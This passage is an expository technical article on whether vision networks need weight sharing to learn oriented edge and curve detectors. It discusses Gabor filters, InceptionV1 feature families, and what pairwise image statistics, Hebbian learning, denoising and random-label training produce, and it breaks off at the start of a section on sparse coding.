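# Do Vision Networks Need Weight Sharing to Learn Oriented Feature Families?

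## What weight sharing does, and what an oriented feature family is

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly for images. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit in an early layer takes its input from a small neighbourhood of the picture. Units at different places in the picture use the same weights, which is called weight sharing. When such a network learns to classify photographs, its early layers develop detectors for edges, lines and curves. These detectors come in sets called oriented feature families, whose units respond to the same feature at different angles. In a family of edge detectors, for example, one unit responds to a vertical edge and the others to edges tilted progressively further, so that together they cover roughly the full range of angles.

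Networks learn these detectors through a combination of the training images, the learning procedure and their wiring, so it is hard to say which of these is responsible. Weight sharing is an obvious candidate, since it is much of what sets convolutional networks apart. But cells in the visual cortex of mammals also respond to edges at particular angles, and Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* that real neurons cannot share weights. This is a reason for doubt, but it does not settle the question, because brains may get their edge detectors in a way that artificial networks cannot.

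### Filters, and three ways to wire a layer

A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The weights, one per pixel, form a small picture called the unit's filter, or receptive field. If the filter has a bright stripe next to a dark one, the sum is largest when the photograph has a bright region next to a dark one in the same place and at the same angle, so the unit works as an edge detector.

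Layers differ in which weights they allow. Pogodin and colleagues set out the difference for a one-dimensional image, a row of $N$ pixels $x_1, \dots, x_N$ feeding a row of $N$ units $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Leaving the nonlinear function aside, the general case is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from pixel $j$ to unit $i$. If every one of these weights is free to take any value, the layer is fully connected. A locally connected layer has the same formula with a restriction: $w_{ij}$ can differ from zero only when $|i-j| \le k/2$, where $k$ is the kernel size, the width of the neighbourhood. A convolutional layer keeps that restriction and adds another, that the weight depends only on the offset between pixel and unit:

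$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{i-j}\, x_j .$$

When $k = 3$, unit 5 takes input from pixels 4, 5 and 6, and unit 6 from pixels 5, 6 and 7. In a locally connected layer, the two units have six separate weights to learn. In a convolutional layer they share three, so the weight from pixel 4 to unit 5 and the weight from pixel 5 to unit 6 are both $w_1$.

Real layers work on two-dimensional images and have several filters at each position. Suppose the image is greyscale and 32 by 32 (1,024 pixels), each neighbourhood is 9 by 9 (81 pixels), and there are 16 filters per position. If we ignore border effects, the counts are as follows.

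| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 81 × 16 | 1,296 |
| Locally connected | 81 × 16 × 1,024 positions | 1,327,104 |
| Fully connected | 1,024 × 16 × 1,024 positions | 16,777,216 |

Replacing full connectivity with local connectivity cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 13, and sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. Most of the reduction in a convolutional layer therefore comes from sharing. An experiment that removes both local connectivity and sharing at once cannot show which of them mattered.

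### The Gabor function

The edge and line filters that turn up in trained networks, and in the cortex, have a standard mathematical description, the Gabor function. It is a wave of parallel stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, multiplies a strength $A$, an envelope $E$ and a wave $W$:

$$G = A\,E\,W, \qquad E = e^{-u^2/(2\sigma_u^2)}\; e^{-v^2/(2\sigma_v^2)}, \qquad W = \cos(kv + \varphi).$$

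Here $u$ and $v$ are the pixel coordinates after moving the origin to the filter's centre and turning the axes by an angle $\theta$:

$$u = (x-x_0)\cos\theta - (y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad v = (x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta .$$

There are eight adjustable numbers in it (the $k$ here has nothing to do with kernel size):

- $x_0$ and $y_0$ give the centre, which is where in the image the filter looks.
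- $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the widths of the envelope along the stripes and across them.
- $\theta$ is the orientation. At $\theta = 0$ the stripes run along the x-axis.
- $k$ sets how fine the stripes are. Their wavelength is $2\pi/|k|$, and their spatial frequency, the number of stripes per unit of distance, is $|k|/2\pi$.
- $\varphi$ is the phase, the position of the stripes under the envelope. A phase of zero puts a bright stripe in the middle with dark ones on both sides, which suits a line. A quarter-cycle shift puts the boundary between bright and dark in the middle, which suits an edge.
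- $A$ is the overall strength.

The ratio of the two widths also sets a trade-off between precision in orientation and precision in spatial frequency. If the envelope is longer along the stripes than across them ($\sigma_v/\sigma_u < 1$), the filter resolves orientation more sharply than spatial frequency. A ratio above 1 has the opposite effect.

To decide whether a learned filter is "Gabor-like", researchers adjust the numbers that define a Gabor function until it fits the filter as closely as possible, then check how good the fit is. They choose their own cut-off, so "Gabor filter" may not mean quite the same thing in two reports. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, a modelling study of the visual system, a unit passes if the pixel-by-pixel correlation between filter and fit exceeds 0.4. That is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4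 leaves more than four fifths of the variation in the filter unexplained.

### Five properties that people run together

Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* describes the receptive fields of simple cells, a common cell type in the primary visual cortex, as localised, oriented and bandpass. Localised means that the filter's large weights lie in one small region. Oriented means that the filter responds most to structure at one angle. Bandpass means that the filter is selective for spatial frequency, so it responds much more to stripes of a certain fineness than to coarser or finer ones.

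A Gabor filter has all of these properties, but a filter can have some without the others. A set of stripes running across the entire image is oriented and selective for spatial frequency but not localised. A bright spot with a dark ring around it is localised and selective for spatial frequency but has no preferred angle. A single large weight with zeros everywhere else is as localised as a filter can be, but it responds equally to stripes of every angle and spatial frequency.

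A set of filters can have two more properties. It can repeat the same filter across positions, so that some unit detects a vertical edge wherever the edge falls, and it can repeat the same filter across orientations. A set can have either property without the other. For example, vertical edge detectors at all 1,024 positions of the small image above repeat only across positions, while a dozen edge detectors in the top left corner, each turned 15 degrees from the last, repeat only across orientations.

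Experiments on weight sharing often measure only some of these properties. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks on artificial images and looked for what they call the hallmarks of convolution: local connectivity, the same weights at different units, and tiling, meaning that the local filters together cover the whole image. None of these hallmarks requires oriented filters, so a network could show all three with filters that are round blobs.

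### Rotated copies in InceptionV1

The best-documented oriented families are in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network for recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued many of its units that are transformed versions of one another in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers, where they include detectors for edges, lines and curves, and "high-low frequency" detectors, which respond to a boundary between fine texture and smooth surface. Other units repeat at different sizes or in different colours. In later layers, left-right mirror pairs replace rotated copies.

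The standard example of an oriented feature family is a set of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a curve facing a different way. The units sit a few layers into the network, so their weights can't be read simply as a picture in pixels, and they count as copies because of how they respond. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) took images that excite one of the ten, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of all ten. Each unit's response rises and falls smoothly around its preferred angle, and as one unit stops responding, the next starts. Synthetic curves with controlled angle and radius produced the same pattern, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the units' average.

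Olah and colleagues describe this with the mathematical notion of equivariance. A function $f$ is equivariant if, for every transformation $g$ in some group,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

Transforming the input and then applying the function $f$ gives the same result as applying $f$ and then transforming the output in a corresponding way. For an ordinary convolutional layer, the transformation $g$ is a shift. If the image moves three pixels to the right, the pattern of activity does too, except at borders and in layers that skip positions. For the curve detectors, $g$ is a rotation, and $f(x)$ is a list of ten numbers, one for how strongly each detector fires at a given place. Rotating the image around that place gives the same ten numbers, reassigned to different detectors.

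The equation holds only approximately for the curve detectors. Exact equivariance under a group of ten rotations would need ten identical detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, but Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles that the ten units cover. A handful of other units that respond to curves at two quite different angles partly explain the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Some of the patterns match the known curve detectors, and others respond to curves at angles where no single unit does. The autoencoder split one of the two-angle units mainly into two ordinary curve patterns, plus a leftover two-angle pattern that shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder's solutions sparser.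 Gorton presents this as an early report based on examples. If it holds up, counting rotated copies unit by unit can miss members of the family.

Not every family in the catalogue has been examined this closely. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the survey that sorted the early units into families, describes many of its groupings as "categories of convenience". The rotation tests provide stronger support for grouping the curve detectors as a family.

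The rotated copies also appear in the weights. Units that respond to fine texture excite each high-low frequency detector on one side of its receptive field, and units that respond to the absence of fine texture excite it on the other. From one detector to the next, this arrangement of weights rotates by the same angle as the preferred boundary. Similarly, curve detectors in one layer excite detectors in a later layer that have the same orientation and inhibit those that face the opposite way, and the spatial layout of these weights rotates with the later detector's orientation.

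### Convolution does not rotate anything

Weight sharing does not directly explain these rotated copies. In terms of the Gabor function, a convolutional layer applies each filter at every centre $(x_0, y_0)$ without changing $\theta$. The 1,296 weights in the example above make up 16 filters of 81 weights each, and nothing in the architecture ties one filter to another. The layer would still share weights if all 16 filters were vertical edge detectors, and it already does so before training, when the filters are random noise.

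Even a convolutional network has to learn each rotated copy of a feature from the data. Convolution requires the weight between two units to stay the same when both units shift by the same amount. An architecture can supply the rotated copies if it also requires the weight to stay the same when both units turn by the same angle. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated versions. Its accuracy was very poor because they had made no effort to tune it, but it developed counterparts of several of the original's families, including curve detectors. InceptionV1 had learned roughly the same arrangement without the rotation constraint.

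Convolutional networks have no rule that copies filters across angles, so something else must produce the rotated copies, which partly answers the question about weight sharing. The same cause might also produce copies across positions without weight sharing. Olah and colleagues believe it does. They write that a fully connected network trained on a visual task will learn "Gabor filters at different positions, orientations, and scales" in its first layer, and that convolution only removes the need to learn the shifted ones. They state this as background and give no experiment for it. Ingrosso and Goldt state nearly the reverse, that fully connected networks trained to classify images do not develop convolutional structure unless researchers add special regularisation, meaning extra terms or procedures that push the weights towards it. The two claims conflict because Gabor filters are localised,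 and localised filters are among the things Ingrosso and Goldt say are missing. The claims are not exact opposites, though, since a network could have some Gabor filters without a full set of matching copies. Deciding between them requires examining the filters of fully connected networks trained on photographs.

### What "needed" can mean

Some of the disagreement goes away once one asks what weight sharing is supposed to be needed for.

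Without weight sharing, a fully connected layer can still represent any filters that a convolutional layer can. If its weights to distant pixels are zero and its remaining weights are the same at every position, it computes exactly what the convolutional layer does. Ingrosso and Goldt make this point and conclude that the difficulty lies in learning such weights.

The argument so far leaves open whether gradient descent finds such filters on real data. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each of them a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Good filters may exist among the possible settings of the 16.8 million weights without training ever reaching them, because the network can often reduce its errors on the training images in some other way. The kind of data also matters. Ingrosso and Goldt got localised,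 tiling filters out of fully connected networks, but they used artificial images designed for the purpose, so their result doesn't settle whether the same happens with photographs.

Simple arithmetic makes a strong case that weight sharing reduces the training images, computation and memory a network needs. Suppose an edge at a particular angle appears in one of every hundred neighbourhoods. A shared filter gets about ten examples of it from each 1,024-position image, while a unit with its own weights at one fixed position gets about one example per hundred images. A fully connected unit must also learn that the 943 pixels outside its neighbourhood are irrelevant. Olah and colleagues credit convolution with a "massive increase in statistical efficiency" for this reason. The arithmetic doesn't imply that a network without sharing would fail to find the filters given enough images.

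Classification accuracy is a separate matter from whether a network learns an oriented feature family. Pogodin and colleagues report that locally connected networks do worse than convolutional ones on hard image tasks. Lower accuracy might go with worse filters, or it might come from later layers even though the first layer has good edge detectors, so one has to look at the filters to tell.

### Some statistics of images

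If the architecture does not build in the oriented filters, something about photographs must help produce them. The debate over what that is relies on a few statistical terms.

The covariance of two pixels measures how much their values vary together across a collection of images. If $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ minus its mean, the covariance of pixels $i$ and $j$ is $C_{ij} = \langle x_i x_j \rangle$, where the angle brackets denote an average over images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so their covariance is high. The means and covariances together are called the pairwise statistics.

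A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve, extended here to many pixels at once. Its means and covariances determine it completely. Researchers can therefore create a control for a set of images by measuring the set's means and covariances, then drawing new images from the Gaussian distribution that has the same ones. This Gaussian clone matches the original set in every pairwise respect and has no other structure. When Ingrosso and Goldt made clones of artificial images with sharp edges, the clones looked blurry.

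What the clone loses is higher-order statistics, the dependencies among three or more pixels that the covariances do not capture. A straight edge is a fact about a whole row of pixels changing together, so it is natural to look for edges there. Higher-order cumulants measure these dependencies. The fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four pixels minus the part that the covariances already account for:

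$$\Delta T_{ijkl} = \langle x_i x_j x_k x_l \rangle - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}.$$

For Gaussian data it is exactly zero, whichever four pixels one picks.

Excess kurtosis applies the same idea to a single quantity $y$ with mean zero, such as one pixel or the output of one filter:

$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\langle y^4 \rangle}{\langle y^2 \rangle^2} - 3 .$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. It is positive for a quantity with heavy tails, which mostly stays near zero but occasionally takes a very large value, and negative for a quantity with few extremes. If a pixel is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, its square and fourth power are always 1, so its excess kurtosis is $1/1 - 3 = -2$, the lowest value possible for any distribution.

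If a filter adds up 81 such pixels with equal weights, and the pixels are independent, the excess kurtosis of the sum is $-2/81$, or about $-0.025$. The sum is hardly distinguishable from a Gaussian, even though each pixel has the lowest possible excess kurtosis, because adding many independent values obscures the shapes of their individual distributions. For a filter's output to be clearly non-Gaussian, either a few large weights must dominate the sum or the pixels under the filter must depend on one another.

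## What pairwise pixel statistics can and cannot produce

Covariances between pixels are the easiest statistics of photographs to measure, and mathematicians understand their consequences well. If covariances were enough to produce localised, oriented filters such as edge detectors, any learning procedure that responds to correlations between pixels would find these filters, whether or not its units shared weights.

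### Why the covariances lead to waves

In a large and varied collection of photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, but hardly on where the pair lies in the picture. Statistics with this property are called translation-invariant, or stationary. If we bend a row of $N$ pixels into a ring, so that the last pixel is next to the first, the covariance becomes $C_{ij} = c(i-j)$, with the offset counted around the ring. The covariance matrix is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

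An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a filter is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix and its squared weights add up to 1, the eigenvalue is the variance of the filter's output. For a circulant covariance matrix, waves are eigenvectors. Multiplying the matrix by a wave that completes $f$ cycles around the ring, with any phase $\varphi$, gives the same wave back:

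$$\sum_{j} c(i-j)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f j}{N}+\varphi\right) = \lambda_f \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f i}{N}+\varphi\right), \qquad \lambda_f = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} c(m)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f m}{N}\right).$$

The sine terms cancel because the covariance is the same in both directions around the ring.

In an example ring of four pixels, each pixel has variance 1, covariance 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, and covariance 0.2 with the opposite pixel, so the first row of the covariance matrix is (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5).

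| Cycles around the ring | Wave | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are the same wave in two positions, and any mixture of them, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), is also an eigenvector. So the covariances determine how much variance each frequency has, but not where the wave's peaks fall.

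In two dimensions the waves are $\cos(2\pi(f_x x + f_y y)/N + \varphi)$. The ratio of $f_x$ to $f_y$ sets the angle of the stripes, and their overall size sets how fine the stripes are. Each wave has an orientation and a spatial frequency but no location. Some eigenvectors don't have a single orientation either. If vertical and horizontal stripes of the same fineness have equal variance, their sum is also an eigenvector, and it looks like a soft checkerboard. Real photographs don't wrap around at their borders, so their eigenvectors are only approximately waves.

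### Principal components of photographs

Principal component analysis (PCA) lists the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix in order of decreasing variance. The first component is the unit-length filter whose output varies most. Each later component is the unit-length filter whose output varies most among those at right angles to all earlier components.

For stationary images the order depends on the power spectrum, which is the variance at each spatial frequency. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, cite the standard finding that the power of natural images falls off as $1/f^2$. Doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the variance, so coarse waves come first. The spectrum also has no built-in size. The total variance between frequency $f$ and $2f$ is proportional to

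$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{1}{f'^2}\, 2\pi f'\, df' = 2\pi \ln 2,$$

which is the same for every $f$. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, calls this invariance to scale perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

Early studies of the components seemed more encouraging than the mathematics of waves suggests. In *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves*, Baddeley and Hancock (1991) used a neural network to extract the components of real-world images and found a Gaussian blob, followed by horizontal and vertical derivative filters of increasing order. Two of the components acted as bar detectors, with orientation selectivity similar to estimates from human vision. In *The principal components of natural images*, Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992) again found derivatives of Gaussians and compared them to filters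 in the visual cortex. The components did not depend on scale for photographs but did for images of text, where one component responded to the gaps between words.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, instead describe this kind of analysis as a global frequency analysis that cannot account for localised edge detectors. They computed all 144 components of 12 by 12 pixel patches and found filters that filled the patch, with finer stripes in later components.

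The two descriptions are compatible. In a window that fits only half a cycle, a wave appears as one bright side and one dark side, which is an edge filter. A full cycle can look like a bar. Later components fit more stripes into the window and stop resembling edges or bars. Rao and Ballard likewise compare the components with neurons and find that the low-order ones look like oriented filters, while the higher-order ones are unlike any known receptive field. These filters are local because of the window the researcher chose. Photographs are roughly scale-invariant, so enlarging the window should mostly enlarge the filters. A 12-pixel window gives an edge filter 12 pixels wide, and a 100-pixel window gives one 100 pixels wide.

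### Whitening with one output per pixel

PCA is only one way to use the covariances. Another is to look for a set of filters whose outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is called whitening. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the filters, the requirement is $WCW^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This has infinitely many solutions:

$$W = R\,C^{-1/2}, \qquad R \text{ any matrix with } RR^\top = I.$$

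The matrix $R$ mixes the outputs but keeps them uncorrelated. One choice of $R$ gives the principal components, each rescaled to variance 1. With $R = I$ the filter matrix is symmetric, and Bell and Sejnowski call this solution ZCA. Of all whitening transforms, ZCA changes the image least, as measured by the average squared difference between $Wx$ and $x$. Each output therefore stays close to one particular pixel.

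For the four-pixel ring, $C^{-1/2}$ has the same waves as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $1/\sqrt{2.2}$, $1/\sqrt{0.8}$ and $1/\sqrt{0.2}$. Adding the waves back together gives a first row of about (1.29, −0.39, 0.17, −0.39), with a strong positive weight on the pixel itself and negative weights on its neighbours. The other three rows are the same filter shifted round the ring.

The same thing happens with photographs. Bell and Sejnowski's symmetric filters each had a centre one pixel wide and an opposing surround, and they differed only in position, though nothing required them to match. The covariance is the same everywhere, so its inverse square root is too, and this is enough to produce localised filters that repeat across positions without weight sharing. The filters are round, so they have no orientation.

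The whitening filters' selectivity for spatial frequency is also incomplete. Whitening boosts the weakest frequencies, which in photographs carry fine detail, so the filters respond most to the finest stripes the pixel grid allows. Atick and Redlich, whose theory Rao and Ballard summarise, also assumed that high frequencies are mostly noise and should be suppressed. With that assumption, the filters have wider centres and prefer intermediate frequencies, like retinal ganglion cells.

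### Gaussian data cannot single out a localised filter

Photographs also contain higher-order statistics, which Gaussian data lack. If Gaussian data are also white, the output of every filter with unit norm has the same bell-shaped distribution, with variance 1. On four such pixels, for example, the single-pixel filter (1, 0, 0, 0), the edge filter (½, ½, −½, −½) and the uniform filter (½, ½, ½, ½) have identical output statistics. A learner that optimises variance, kurtosis or any other measure of a single filter's output therefore has no reason to prefer an edge detector.

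Without whitening, the variances do favour some frequencies, but they still don't favour localised filters. For translation-invariant data the variance of a filter's output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x) = \sum_f \lambda_f\, |\hat w_f|^2,$$

where $|\hat w_f|^2$ is the part of the filter's squared weight that lies in waves of frequency $f$. The phases of the waves do not enter. On the four-pixel ring, the single-pixel filter (1, 0, 0, 0) is a sum of waves whose peaks coincide at the first pixel. Shifting the fastest wave by half a cycle turns it into (½, ½, −½, ½), which spreads over the entire ring. Both filters have output variance 1, and on Gaussian data their outputs have exactly the same distribution.

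Bell and Sejnowski argue that pairwise methods fail because an edge consists of waves of many frequencies that line up in phase at one place, and covariances capture only the amplitudes of those waves.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) considered networks trained by gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with random labels, assuming that the distribution of starting weights had no preferred direction. Any transformation that mixes only eigenvectors of the input covariance with equal eigenvalues leaves the inputs, the starting weights and the training rule statistically unchanged, so the distribution of trained weights must also stay the same. If the inputs are white, all eigenvalues are equal and no direction in pixel space is more likely than another. If the inputs are stationary, shifting the phase of any one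 wave is a transformation of this kind, so a fully connected network is as likely to learn a phase-scrambled version of an edge filter as the edge filter itself. The argument doesn't cover informative labels, which could favour particular filters.

### Oriented cells from noise

Pairwise statistics can still produce oriented units if each unit is restricted to a small neighbourhood. *From basic network principles to neural architecture* (Linsker, 1986) describes the classic case, a model of the developing visual system. The network has several layers of linear units and learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. The connections between layers are local and initially random, and the layers mature one at a time. Linsker specified no orientation, yet oriented cells appeared even without input from the environment. This was biologically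 interesting because macaque monkeys have orientation-selective cells at birth, before any structured visual experience (Linsker, 1990, *Perceptual Neural Organization*).

Random noise can drive this process because neighbouring cells in one layer average overlapping sets of noisy inputs, so their activities are correlated. The next layer receives correlated input with no picture in it. MacKay and Miller (1990), in *Analysis of Linsker's simulations of Hebbian rules*, worked out what happens then. Averaged over inputs, the rule for a cell's weights is

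$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = k_1 + \sum_j (Q_{ij} + k_2)\, w_j ,$$

where $Q$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants, and each weight stops changing when it reaches a fixed limit. The covariances are the only fact about the inputs in the equation. Each eigenvector of $Q + k_2 J$ (with $J$ a matrix of ones) grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate, and the one with the largest eigenvalue usually sets the pattern before the weights reach their limits.

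Linsker placed the connections densely near the centre of each neighbourhood and more sparsely towards its edge. MacKay and Miller solved for the leading eigenvectors, using this round window and correlations that fade smoothly with distance. In terms of the distance $r$ from the centre and the angle $\theta$ around it, these eigenvectors are as follows.

| Pattern | Formula | Eigenvalue, $k_2 = 0$ | Eigenvalue, $k_2 = -3$ |
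|---|---|---|---|
| All one sign | $e^{-r^2/2R}$ | 2.26 | −17.8 |
| Two lobes, one positive and one negative | $r\cos\theta\; e^{-r^2/2R}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centre and surround | $(1 - r^2/r_0^2)\, e^{-r^2/2R}$ | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The formulas are for $k_2 = 0$, and $R$ and $r_0$ depend on the size of the window and the range of the correlations. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both zero, the pattern with weights of one sign dominates. A large negative $k_2$ holds the sum of the weights near a fixed value, so that pattern no longer grows fastest. The two-lobed pattern already sums to zero, so $k_2$ has no effect on it, and it now grows fastest, making the cell an edge detector. Raising $k_1$ to an intermediate value gives the centre-surround pattern a head start, and it dominates instead. MacKay and Miller found that an even density of connections gives qualitatively the same patterns, although Linsker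 had suspected that an uneven density might be essential for centre-surround cells.

The two-lobed pattern is the first derivative of the Gaussian above it in the table, up to a constant. The leading patterns in a network driven by noise are thus the same Gaussian and first-derivative shapes that Baddeley and Hancock extracted from photographs in early work with PCA. Smooth correlations seen through a small window seem to be enough to produce these shapes, so their resemblance to cortical cells is little evidence about edges in photographs.

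The two-lobed pattern can point in any direction with the same eigenvalue, because $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ can be combined to give $\cos(\theta - \alpha)$ for any $\alpha$. Random differences in the starting weights decide the angle, so a population of such cells can include rotated copies. The cells' receptive fields are local only because their connections are local. The method also depends on the constants, and MacKay and Miller warn that the constraint these constants impose, along with negative connections, may be biologically problematic.

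### The best linear denoiser is local

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. When a trained model estimates a clean pixel, it relies mainly on nearby noisy pixels. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) traced this locality to correlations between pixels, whereas earlier work had attributed it to the convolutional architecture. They showed that the best possible linear denoiser is similarly local, although its definition does not require it to be convolutional.

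For centred images with covariance $C$ and added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter, $C(C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) shows in a proof that, for stationary data, this matrix is circulant because $C$ is, so it acts as a convolution. The filter multiplies each wave by $\lambda_f/(\lambda_f + \sigma^2)$, keeping the frequencies where the image is stronger than the noise. On the four-pixel ring with $\sigma^2 = 1$, its first row is about (0.44, 0.13, −0.01, 0.13), so the estimate for a pixel depends mostly on that pixel, a little on its neighbours and hardly at all on the opposite pixel.

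Even for a fully connected linear layer trained to denoise, the optimum would be one local filter repeated at every position. Like symmetric whitening, denoising assigns each output to a pixel. This assignment supplies the phase information that covariances can't, making the filter's component waves line up at that pixel and largely cancel elsewhere. A classifier's hidden units have no assigned pixels, so the result doesn't carry over to them. The denoising filter is also an unoriented weighted average, at least when the image statistics have no preferred direction.

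Locality disappears if the data are not translation-invariant. On specialised datasets, Lukoianov and colleagues found very different patterns that approximated the principal components of the data. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) also notes that the dependence of one output pixel on the others "can be far from being local". The linear theory is still useful for understanding deep models of ordinary images. Lukoianov and colleagues built a denoiser that has no trained network and averages training images pixel by pixel, and it matched a deep model's outputs better than earlier hand-designed formulas did. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), the denoiser weights each training image by how closely it matches the noisy input in the pixels that the Wiener filter picks out. But photographs also have higher-order dependencies, which reach farther than the covariances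 imply, according to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026).

### Training with random labels

Training a classifier on randomly labeled photographs tests whether informative labels matter. If it learns first-layer weights similar to those learned with the true labels, the structure must come from the images and the training procedure.

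Maennel and colleagues ran this test. Their theorem implies that, for Gaussian inputs, the covariance matrix of the trained first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors as that of the data. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the weights of a small convolutional network stayed closely aligned with the covariance of the image patches, whether the labels were real or random. They also trained 70 larger networks on random labels and pooled the filters. The leading eigenvectors of the pooled weights looked like those of the patches, although the individual filters showed no obvious structure.

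They also found that networks pre-trained on random labels learned faster on new images. In a simple convolutional network, random filters drawn with the same covariance as the trained ones reproduced almost all of this advantage. Almost everything useful that the first layer had learned was therefore in the pairwise statistics of its filter weights.

A later and more quantitative test came from Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*. For each principal component $u_i$ of the image patches, they measured how strongly the $K$ first-layer filters $w_k$ respond to it:

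$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k \cdot u_i)^2 .$$

The list of these values, the energy profile, shows the layer's sensitivity from coarse to fine detail. Profiles from true and random labels had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 on three datasets, while profiles before and after training were nearly uncorrelated. For a simplified linear convolutional network, Chowers and Weiss derived the profile after $t$ training steps of size $\eta$. Up to a constant and a small term from the starting weights, it is

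$$e_i \propto \frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the patches along component $i$. Early in training this is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so coarse patterns dominate. After unlimited training it approaches $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which is whitening. In between, the layer is most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, as real networks are. The formula's correlation with the profiles of standard networks was 0.9 or higher, including on ImageNet.

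The derivation assumes that labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, and Chowers and Weiss confirmed this assumption for CIFAR10 and part of ImageNet. When they defined new categories by the energy in one component, the first-layer energy profiles learned from true labels and from random labels were no longer similar. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, but ordinary object categories barely affect its energy profile.

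Neither study shows that random labels produce edge detectors, because the energy profile cannot distinguish localised edge filters from shapeless mixtures of them. Mixing the filters with any matrix $R$ of the kind that appears in whitening leaves the profile unchanged. The studies also don't test weight sharing, since their networks trained on photographs were convolutional. Chowers and Weiss also found that networks with a frozen random first layer performed about as well as fully trained ones, so good accuracy is not evidence that a network has good filters.

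### Which of the five properties follow

The covariances of translation-invariant images can produce each of the five properties of an oriented feature family under some constraint, but no single constraint produces all five.

| Added constraint | Localised | Oriented | Selective for spatial frequency | Copies across positions | Copies across orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters at right angles, ordered by variance (PCA of whole images) | No | Yes, except where variances tie | Yes | No | Yes, as stripes across the image |
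| One output per pixel (symmetric whitening, linear denoising) | Yes | No | Only in whitening with noise suppression | Yes | No |
| A small window (PCA of patches, Linsker's network) | Only by the window | Yes, for many filters | Yes, broadly | Only by repeating the window | Possible if the window is round |

None of these constraints makes a filter both oriented and smaller than the region its unit can use. Local connections can therefore replace weight sharing in producing simple edge detectors, because they limit each unit to a small region. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit receives every pixel. Bell and Sejnowski used independent component analysis, which uses higher-order statistics as well as covariances, to find small oriented filters within 12 by 12 pixel patches.

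## What non-Gaussian image structure adds: sparse coding and independent components

Edges depend on the phases of an image's component waves, which covariances don't capture, so a method that finds small edge detectors inside a larger window has to use higher-order statistics. In the 1990s two such methods, sparse coding and independent component analysis, learned localised, oriented filters from patches of photographs without weight sharing.

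### An edge is an alignment of waves

Consider a ring of $N$ pixels, half of them bright ($+1$) and half dark ($-1$), with the step from dark to bright at position $x_0$. For large $N$ this pattern is a sum of waves:

$$s(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left[\sin\theta + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\theta + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5\theta + \dots\right], \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi (x-x_0)}{N}.$$

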